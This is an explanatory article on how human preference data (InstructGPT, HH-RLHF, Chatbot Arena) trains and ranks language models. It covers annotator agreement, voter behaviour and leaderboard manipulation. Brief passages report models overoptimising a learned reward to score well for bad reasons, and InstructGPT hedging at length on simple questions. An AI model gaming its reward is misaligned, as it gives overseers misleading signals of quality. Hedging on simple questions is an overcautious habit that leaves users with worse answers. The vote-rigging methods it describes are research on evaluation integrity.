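# Human preference datasets compared: Chatbot Arena, MultiPref, PRISM and later panels

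## How choices between answers become a training signal

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text from the internet. This makes it fluent, but continuing a web page is a different task from helping a person, so developers train it further to give useful answers. For part of this training, they collect many thousands of comparisons by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better.

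A preference dataset is a collection of prompts (the requests people type), two or more answers to each (the candidate responses), and a record of which answer a person preferred. The people who choose are called annotators, whether they are volunteers on a website, paid workers or survey participants. Several such datasets are public, and they differ a great deal. Chatbot Arena, a site launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena and then Arena, collects visitors' votes on answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In MultiPref, four annotators judge every pair of answers. PRISM, Community Alignment and HUMAINE recruit people of known and varied backgrounds. The choices in all of these datasets are, or could be, turned into a training signal by the same methods.

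### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose someone who has a cat gets a dog and asks how to introduce the two. One candidate response recommends going slowly, giving each animal its own safe space and calling a professional if serious trouble starts. The other claims that feeding the animals side by side at every meal always works, and supports this with an invented statistic about pet owners. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces this example from the instructions that the AI company Anthropic gave its annotators. An annotator who follows those instructions picks the slow introduction, and this choice adds one row to the dataset.

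One row is of little use by itself, since hardly anyone will ask that exact question again. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what annotators would choose on prompts they never saw. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of its GPT-3 model. They took a language model already trained on example answers written by people and replaced its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, with one that outputs a single number. That number is the reward model's score for a given prompt and response.

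A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. It gives each item one score and derives the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their scores. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Suppose the slow introduction scores 1.2 and the miracle technique scores 0.5. The difference is 0.7, so the slow introduction should win with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.7)), or about 67% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

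Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.40 if the annotator picked the slow introduction and about 1.10 if the annotator picked the miracle technique. Picking the miracle technique also pushes the two scores about twice as hard (0.67 against 0.33 for each unit of the gap), because the model had given that choice a lower probability. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores come to match how often each kind of response wins. The formula treats a pair that everyone finds nearly equal exactly the same as a pair that splits people into two firm camps.

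Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. Scores of 101.2 and 100.5 would give the same 67%, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero. To check whether the differences are reliable, Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual win rates. They found a close match for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, but models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

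With a reward model in hand, developers can begin preference tuning, which means training the language model itself to produce preferred answers. The language model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For InstructGPT this stage used about 31,000 prompts, none of them with any human label attached. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise was roughly

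score − β × log(probability of the response under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

with β set at 0.02. The penalty is there because a reward model only predicts what people would choose, and enough optimisation will turn up responses that score well for bad reasons. Bai and colleagues measured the effect. They divided their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each half, tuned a language model against one of them and used the other as an outside check. The two agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model inside the training loop gave higher scores than the one outside it.

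Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. Its drawback is that the feedback covers only a fixed set of old responses, often written by other models. Amazon kept a reward model when it trained an openly available base model because a reward model can score whatever the language model writes during training (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Rufus-Air*).

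The early results explain why the method spread. OpenAI's annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Most of these annotators came from the group whose choices had trained the model, but a separate group that had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

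### Prompts, candidate responses and labels

Three separate processes produce a preference dataset, and each one limits what a model can learn from it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a study that extracts recurring features from such datasets, write the probability of any one record as a product:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(candidate responses | prompt) × Pr(choice | prompt, candidate responses)

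The bar means "given". Someone writes a prompt, which decides the topic. One or more language models then write candidate responses, and the choice of models and sampling method determines how much those responses differ. An annotator then chooses between them. Discussion of whose values a model absorbs tends to focus on the last factor, the annotators. A dataset with a perfectly representative panel of annotators can still be narrow, because they see only the responses the models supply.

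*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that speaks to their faith, and others would want a secular one about giving grief time. If the model supplying the candidate responses writes only secular replies, annotators may choose the warmer or the shorter one, but their choices will not reflect their views on religious comfort.

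The Bradley–Terry formula shows why comparisons between secular responses cannot reveal how much annotators value faith. Suppose a response's score is w × warmth + f × faith, where w and f are weights that training has to find. If both responses are secular, faith is zero in each, and their scores differ by w × (difference in warmth) + f × 0, so every value of f fits the data equally well. Even ten thousand more annotators, all of them devout, would not help determine f if they too compared only secular responses. The reward model will still score any religious response that appears during preference tuning, but that score will be a by-product of choices about other things. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone offered an apple or a banana, whose choice cannot show that they wanted a mamey.

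Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature on which the candidate responses in a dataset differ, so that choices can reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response annotators chose. In the grief example, religious comfort is not measurable, but adding religious replies to the candidate responses would make it measurable even before anyone voted. It would become an expressed preference only if the votes leaned one way. An even split would show no overall preference, even if every annotator felt strongly.

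A feature that predicts which response wins may not be the reason it wins. If responses with headings win more often, annotators may like headings, or the models that use headings may also write better answers. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not it was the reason for anyone's choice, so the distinction matters less for training than one might hope.

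### How much annotators agree

Whether a dataset's labels would come out the same with different people is a matter of agreement, and the obvious measure, the percentage of cases in which two annotators make the same choice, flatters the data. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

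A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs when chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, or 40% of the way from chance to full agreement.

The agreement expected by chance depends on the options offered and on annotators' habits. With two options that each annotator picks equally often, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. If a tie is also allowed and all three options are equally popular, it falls to a third, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.55. If there are only two options but both annotators pick the first response shown 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by habit alone, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06. Raw agreement percentages are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different voting buttons.

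### The early contractor datasets

Two datasets from 2022 set the pattern for the field. For InstructGPT, customers experimenting on OpenAI's website wrote 26,584 of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model, and annotators wrote the rest. The annotators were about 40 contractors hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, all generated by OpenAI's models, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They could not see what customers wanted the answers for.

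OpenAI chose these contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. Applicants ranked sample responses and flagged sensitive text, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Once hired, they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, hired without screening, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, which suggests that the screening did not produce the agreement. Only one contractor labeled most comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to cost, so for most of the dataset nobody can tell whether a second person would have chosen differently.

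Annotators were told to favour answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Such instructions can affect how the finished model behaves. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

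In Anthropic's dataset, HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), the same annotators wrote the prompts and judged the responses. Each annotator talked with a model about a subject of their choice, saw two candidate responses at every turn, and picked one to continue with. The models were Anthropic's own, mostly with 52 billion parameters. In one version of the task, annotators sought help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so the conversations got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons, and left out those where the annotator had marked only the weakest degree of preference.

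Annotators relied largely on their own intuition about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The written guidance warned them against rewarding invented facts and told them to treat web links with suspicion, but they still often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

The pool of annotators was small, and their contributions were uneven. Anthropic recruited on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where it invited US-based workers with a high platform rating. When it reviewed their work, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. It later relied on a "select" group of around 30, chosen for the quality of their writing, and had the larger general pool mainly try to provoke bad behaviour. Both companies ran anonymous surveys of their annotators.

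| | InstructGPT (19 replies) | HH-RLHF, general pool (115) | HH-RLHF, select group (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Asian | 53% Southeast Asian, 5% East Asian | 3% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the InstructGPT respondents, and Americans 17%. Only 19 people replied, so each accounts for about five percentage points and the figures are rough. They still show that the two companies got their "human feedback" from quite different groups of people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to a particular set of annotators, who were following particular instructions in a paid job.

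Agreement at Anthropic was lower, with researchers and annotators making the same choice about 63% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.26, against 0.45 for InstructGPT's 72.6%. The conversion is rough, partly because InstructGPT's annotators could declare ties. Also, Anthropic's figure compares annotators with researchers, while InstructGPT's compares annotators with each other. Low agreement does not always mean careless work. Anthropic tried having annotators review each other's conversations and found that people who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because sophisticated answers are harder to tell apart. Discarding annotators for low agreement would have pushed the dataset towards easy questions.

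### Human choices in training today

Preference tuning used to be almost the only method in the last stages of training, but it no longer is. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" as a standard stage. Neither kind of reward requires a person to compare two answers. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running the model's code against tests or comparing its answer to a maths problem with the known solution. A rubric-graded reward typically comes from another language model that marks the response against a list of criteria, which is a form of AI feedback.

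Amazon trained Rufus-Air in eight stages, with automatic checks for mathematics and code near the start and RLHF at the end. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward on open-ended questions is the easiest to exploit, and a short, late stage limits that risk. They commissioned no new human labels. They considered prompts from public Arena data, NVIDIA's human-annotated HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF, and chose 75,815 from HH-RLHF. When they trained with HelpSteer3 prompts, scores rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

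This training of a 2026 model used prompts that people wrote for Anthropic in or before 2022, but not their choices between answers. Instead, an openly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored everything the model wrote. The stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from difficult Arena prompts, from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing and from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts. The judge in that test was also a language model, so the gains reflect human preferences only indirectly.

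NVIDIA makes more direct use of public human choices. For the RLHF stage of a model it released in December 2025, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists three datasets: HelpSteer3, a commercially usable subset of Arena's release of about 140,000 comparisons, and a synthetic set of safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. Its reward model is a generative reward model, a large language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores and ranks them. Human and AI feedback are hard to separate here because the judge is a model trained partly on people's recorded choices.

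NVIDIA is also still gathering new comparisons. For its October 2026 models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a specialist model trained mainly by RLHF on a blend that includes newly collected preference data. The final Super model learns from this teacher and from specialists in reasoning, tool use and vision. The alignment teacher is assigned 20% of the prompts in the first round of this training and 30% in the second, the largest share of any teacher in that round. NVIDIA says the second round targets chat quality, and it gives an Arena-style evaluation as an example of how to measure that. Both companies still use human preferences to improve open-ended conversation, whose quality automatic checks cannot assess, though two companies that publish their recipes are thin evidence for the industry as a whole.

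## Chatbot Arena: volunteers who vote on their own prompts

The Arena votes in NVIDIA's training data were first collected to rank language models, on a site that researchers from three Californian universities opened in April 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors use the newest models for free and the site collects their votes in return. As in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, but nobody hires, pays or trains Arena's voters.

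### From prompt to vote

Visitors write their own prompts, and the site suggests none. Two models answer side by side under the labels Model A and Model B. The visitor can vote at once or keep talking to both until one seems better. The options are A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Most visitors vote quickly, and the average conversation in the early data has 1.3 turns. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation should not sway it. Responses sometimes mention the model's name or maker, and Chiang and colleagues filter out those conversations.

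Visitors compare answers instead of grading them because it would be hard to get thousands of strangers to use one grading scale. Even so, voters pick no winner about a third of the time. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) studied 128,317 English-language battles, as Arena calls its comparisons, from 2024 and 2025. Model A won 34% and model B 35%, while 17% were ties and 15% "both bad". The paper counts a tie as half a win for each model. "Both bad" votes are harder to use because voters are judging the answers against their own standard, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores.

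### Which models meet and how much a vote counts

Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and spreading votes evenly over them would be wasteful, since some pairs need few votes to settle. The rule that Chiang and colleagues designed draws each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about it:

P(pair) ∝ √(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is the variance of its results. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 100 votes and the other 1,000, the rule picks the first about 31 times as often. In a simulation based on 213,576 past votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. For the models' overall scores, the reduction was small, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

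Uneven sampling gives some pairs of models too much influence on the scores. To correct for this, the Bradley–Terry fit divides the loss on each vote by the probability of drawing that pair. A vote on a pair that comes up in 0.1% of battles then counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair that comes up in 1%. The resulting scores estimate what the fit would give if all pairs met equally often.

If the Bradley–Terry model described the votes perfectly, this weighting would hardly matter with enough votes, because any mix of pairs would lead to the same scores. But real votes do not always fit the model. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a loop in Arena's votes on tasks with images: Gemini 2.0 Flash usually beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which usually beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. One score per model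 cannot reproduce this loop, since Gemini 2.0 Flash would need a higher score than itself. Near-even matches could produce such a loop by chance, but the paper also reports loops in other preference data. When votes do not fit the model, the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on the weights.

Anyone who trains a reward model on the public votes gets model pairs in the proportions Arena sampled them. Outsiders can only estimate the weights needed to correct for this. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) write in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that the site favoured new models and uncertain pairs but did not publish the details. When they sent Arena 100 automated prompts on 13 October 2024, a fifth of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, two days before that model's release.

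The leaderboard ranks models using the confidence intervals around their scores. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

### The votes and the public releases

After three months the site had about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses, according to Arena's notice of its first data release. By January 2024 it had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users. English made up 77% of the conversations and Chinese 5%, and no other language reached 2%.

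Chiang and colleagues automatically sorted the prompts into 600 topic clusters, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions. The largest held only 1% of the prompts. Some topics separate models much better than others. The team drew 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 and the weaker Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations, where either model's answer is usually good enough.

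Arena has published several sets of votes, which differ in what they contain:

| Release | Period covered | Size | Text of prompts and answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversations ("33k") | April to June 2023 | About 33,000 | Yes |
| "55k" | Not stated; 64 models | About 55,000 | Yes |
| Log of all battles | April 2023 to August 2024 | 1,799,991 | No |
| "100k" | June to August 2024 | About 100,000 | Yes |
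| "140k" | April to July 2025 | About 140,000 | Yes |
| Web development | 2026 | 6,390 | Yes, with the finished websites |

The log is the largest by far, but no one can train a reward model on it because it has no text. It was made to reproduce the leaderboard.

For the web development release, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (*Interaction-as-a-Judge*, 2026) collected comparisons in which users asked two hidden models to build a website and voted for one of the results. They dropped ties, sites that failed to build and pairs with nearly identical code, and kept only votes from users who had spent one to ten minutes trying out the sites. The time requirement is a crude screen for careless voting, but it does show that voters had time to look at the sites.

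The four text releases together hold at most 330,000 comparisons, or about 0.4% of the more than 82 million votes Arena had reported by the middle of 2026. Arena also reported 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. In January of that year, LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* had put the count at 50 million votes across text, images, web development, search and video. Arena has also become a company that sells evaluations, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $100 million from that service.

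### What is known about the voters

Little is known about who votes on Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. The public log gives the time of each vote, the language of the prompt and a scrambled code derived from the voter's network address. It has no field for age, sex, country, education or occupation. Even the address doesn't reliably identify a person, since people in an office may share one and somebody with a phone and a laptop may have two.

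People select themselves into the data twice, first by coming to the site and then by choosing to vote. Those who vote may well differ from those who read the answers and leave. Arena's totals for mid-2026 work out to about 12 votes per 100 conversations, but this is not a true voting rate, because the site also lets people chat with a single model, where there is nothing to compare.

Most voters vote only occasionally. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted 491,867 address codes behind 1.8 million votes, an average of fewer than four votes per code. The busiest 1% cast 22% of the votes in their main sample, a far lower concentration than in Anthropic's early data.

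Voters have also become harder to please. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions, so changes in the models could not explain changes in the votes. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Harder questions do not seem to be the reason, since the share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-turn English prompts. Among votes from the same address, it rose by 1.90 points a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote.

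Votes that named a winner were much steadier. The stronger model won about two-thirds of them, with no trend during 2024. So "A is better" kept roughly the same meaning in those months, while the meaning of "both are bad" changed. A developer who uses "both are bad" votes to teach a model what counts as an unacceptable answer would be mixing several standards.

### Crowd votes against expert votes

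To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers without seeing the models' names. These experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues consider a sign of decent quality.

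The figure looks less comfortable after a correction for chance, because GPT-4-Turbo was much the stronger model in both match-ups and everyone picked it most of the time. The paper gives each judge's win rate for GPT-4-Turbo, from which one can work out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
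| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% | 0.16 |

The last two columns are a rough conversion that treats every vote as a choice between two options, so counting ties would change them. With 160 battles, each agreement figure could also easily be off by several points. Still, the figures suggest that a single Arena vote is weak evidence of which answer an expert would prefer. In the second match-up, the experts did not agree very well with each other either.

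Voters and experts still both put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead of Llama-2-13B, though the voters gave it a smaller lead. Its win rate was 81% with voters, compared with 87% and 89% with experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Random mistakes largely average out over thousands of votes, in a leaderboard or in a reward model. Overlooked errors are more of a problem because missing one favors the answer that contains it.

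### Careless and manipulated votes

Voters gain nothing by reading carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, have a simple formula for what carelessness does to data from ordinary users. Let p be the share of attentive people who would choose answer A, and let η (the Greek letter eta) be a voter's attentiveness, from 0 for someone tossing a coin to 1 for someone who always pays attention. Then

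P(vote for A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

If 70% of attentive people prefer A, a voter who is attentive 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random has a 68% chance of voting for A. Careless votes therefore pull results towards an even split without favouring any particular model.

Careless votes can still change the lower ranks. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in the 55,000-vote release with random ones. Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st and Llama-2-7B stayed 21st. Because one model rose and another fell, the effect looks more like noise than bias. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, so their ranks already rested on relatively few votes. Nobody has measured what share of real Arena votes is careless, so the 10% is an assumption.

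Careless voters are difficult to find. A company with paid annotators can slip in questions with known answers or ask the same thing twice, but Arena's users write their own prompts. Cai and Li suggest pairing a strong model with a weaker one and checking how often each person picks the strong one. However, they point out that an attentive person who prefers the strong model 60% of the time produces the same votes as someone with an attentiveness of 0.2 who prefers it whenever they look. The method also needs a long record for each person, and the average Arena address has fewer than four votes.

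Disagreement with other people is not a reliable warning sign either. Zhao and colleagues gave four motivated computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 depending on the models and the aspect of the answer they were judging.

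A developer could deliberately raise its model's rank by recognising that model's anonymous answers and voting for them. It could recognise them by calculating how likely its model would have been to write each word. Zhao and colleagues built a detector for Llama-2-7B that recognised 91% of that model's answers and correctly rejected 88% of the others. In their simulation, a developer who controlled 10% of the votes and always supported its own model moved Llama-2-13B from 39th to 28th. Their 100 automated prompts also got past the live site's bot detection, and they voted "tie" each time to avoid spoiling the data.

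*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates from simulations that manipulating the leaderboard takes a few thousand votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) finds that hundreds can be enough if the manipulator also votes in battles where the favoured model does not appear. This works because the Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the scores together, so a vote against a rival can help the favoured model indirectly. Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

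Besides bot detection, Arena limits the number of votes per IP address per day and looks for voters whose choices differ from the usual pattern on the same pairs. Chiang and colleagues tested this check on 25 ordinary users and 25 suspicious ones, such as people who had typed "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 suspicious users.

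A few hundred rigged votes would probably matter little for training, since they would be well under 1% of a release of 140,000. But careless voting is spread throughout the dataset and makes all of it less informative.

### Style control and sentiment control

By the summer of 2024, some rankings looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, tested whether long, heavily formatted answers were winning votes regardless of their content.

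The method adds features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g × z)))

where a and b are the models' scores as before, z is the difference in length between the two answers and g is a weight that the fit has to find. If long answers win more often than the models' scores would predict, g comes out positive and absorbs the effect, and the scores no longer get credit for it. LMSYS measured the difference relative to the combined length of the two answers. The gap between 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) is then 20/1,020, or 0.02, while the gap between 20 and 40 tokens is 20/60, or 0.33. It then rescaled the result so that length could be compared with other features.

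The other features were the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even match, an advantage of one unit in rescaled length gives an answer a 56% chance of winning, and an advantage of one unit in lists gives it a 51% chance. When length was left out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists seems to come from answers with lists tending to be longer.

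Several ranks moved a good deal:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The last column is not necessarily the true order with style removed. As LMSYS acknowledged, some things, such as working through a reasoning problem step by step, make an answer both longer and better. The formula may credit part of that benefit to length rather than to the model. Only an experiment that varied length while holding the content fixed could separate the two, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials.

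In April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each conversation's answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. In a formula that also included length and formatting, very positive answers had a weight of 0.029 and neutral ones −0.026, each roughly a tenth the size of the weight for length (0.238). Emojis made almost no difference after accounting for tone. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

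Tone looks more important in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures don't control for model quality, and the more cheerful models may also have been better. Oddly, very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suspects this is because some people ask a chatbot to insult them and are pleased when it does.

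Both controls adjust the leaderboard but leave the published votes unchanged. A reward model trained on those votes will learn the voters' preference for length and cheerfulness unless its developers correct for it.

### One prompt, one voter

Arena's strength is that its prompts are real and new. People ask about things they want to know or do at that moment, and developers can't have trained a model on the exact questions in advance, as they can with a fixed test. Voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they know better than any hired annotator what they wanted. The data are good evidence of how people who like trying out chatbots react to answers in a chat window. Chiang and colleagues caution that the data may not reflect how people use models inside other products, and that they studied helpfulness but not safety.

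Because volunteers write their own prompts, each prompt generally gets one vote. An even split between two models could therefore come from indifferent voters or from two opposed camps. Fradkin and colleagues address this with a statistical model in which people's tastes vary, and conclude that they vary a lot. They predict that choosing among ten models' answers based on the prompt alone would beat always using Gemini 2.5 Pro 54% of the time, and that also considering the user's tastes would raise this to 65%. These are predictions from a fitted model, since the data contain no case of two people disagreeing about the same pair of answers. In their simulation, learning each person's tastes from 40 choices closed only 58% of the gap between ignoring those tastes and knowing them fully.

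Chatbot Arena did not ask voters for demographic information, so researchers cannot tell whether preferences differ by age or gender. They can still compare votes on Russian prompts with votes on English ones.

A vote also doesn't establish that an answer was true. Fradkin and colleagues found that voters valued accuracy most, but they had to get the accuracy scores from another language model because the votes contain none. In Arena's own example of a "very negative" tone, someone asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense. The reply is correct but rude, and a vote against it would be recorded the same way as a vote against an answer that had made up a date.

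## What happened when developers tuned models to user votes

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, so developers have an incentive to build models that its voters like. This led to a public dispute in the spring of 2025, when researchers criticised Arena for letting large companies pick their best scores from many private attempts, and Meta advertised the score of a model it had not released. That spring, OpenAI also withdrew a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up clicks. Such problems can arise when people reward the wrong thing or when a developer draws the wrong conclusion from sound votes, and better voters would help only with the first.

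### Private tests before release

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Visitors vote on them as they do on any other model, and Arena privately tells the developer each model's score. If the developer never releases a model, its score never appears on the leaderboard. A developer can therefore enter several variants at once and release only the one that did best.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how common this was. They gathered about 2 million battles and the leaderboard records of 243 models from 42 developers, but Arena removes private models from the data it publishes. So between January and March 2025 they also ran a script that collected 5,864 battles from the live site, about 150 a day. The script asked both anonymous models "Who are you?", then asked a question easy enough that both should get it right, and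 voted for a tie. Arena filters out conversations like these, so the script should not have affected the rankings.

On the main leaderboard, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but only one each from xAI and the smaller Reka, and none from academic labs. The paper places all 27 Meta variants in March, shortly before the release of Llama 4, although its own log shows two of them on the site in February. Another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard bring Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' own replies about who made them. For "kronus", 73 replies named Meta, but for "unicorn-engine-4" only one did.

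Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. Its newest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time, according to The Logic. The paper discloses the authors' ties to Cohere and explains that the study began when Cohere staff noticed that one of their models was getting few battles. Arena has an interest too, since its business depends on people trusting the leaderboard.

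### What the best of 27 gains by luck

If a developer enters 27 equally good variants, some will score above their true value and others below it, because Arena estimates each score from a limited number of votes. For a model in evenly matched battles, Singh and colleagues put the typical size of this error, called the standard error, at 347.4 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes.

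The developer will release the variant with the highest estimate, which is almost certainly one that landed above its true value. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the highest of k such estimates lies above the average, in standard errors:

(0.2069 × ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴

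For k = 27 the result is 2.00, so the developer can expect to publish a score two standard errors (about 13 points) too high without having improved anything.

| Equally good variants | Expected excess of the best score | In points, at 1,000 votes each | In points, at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

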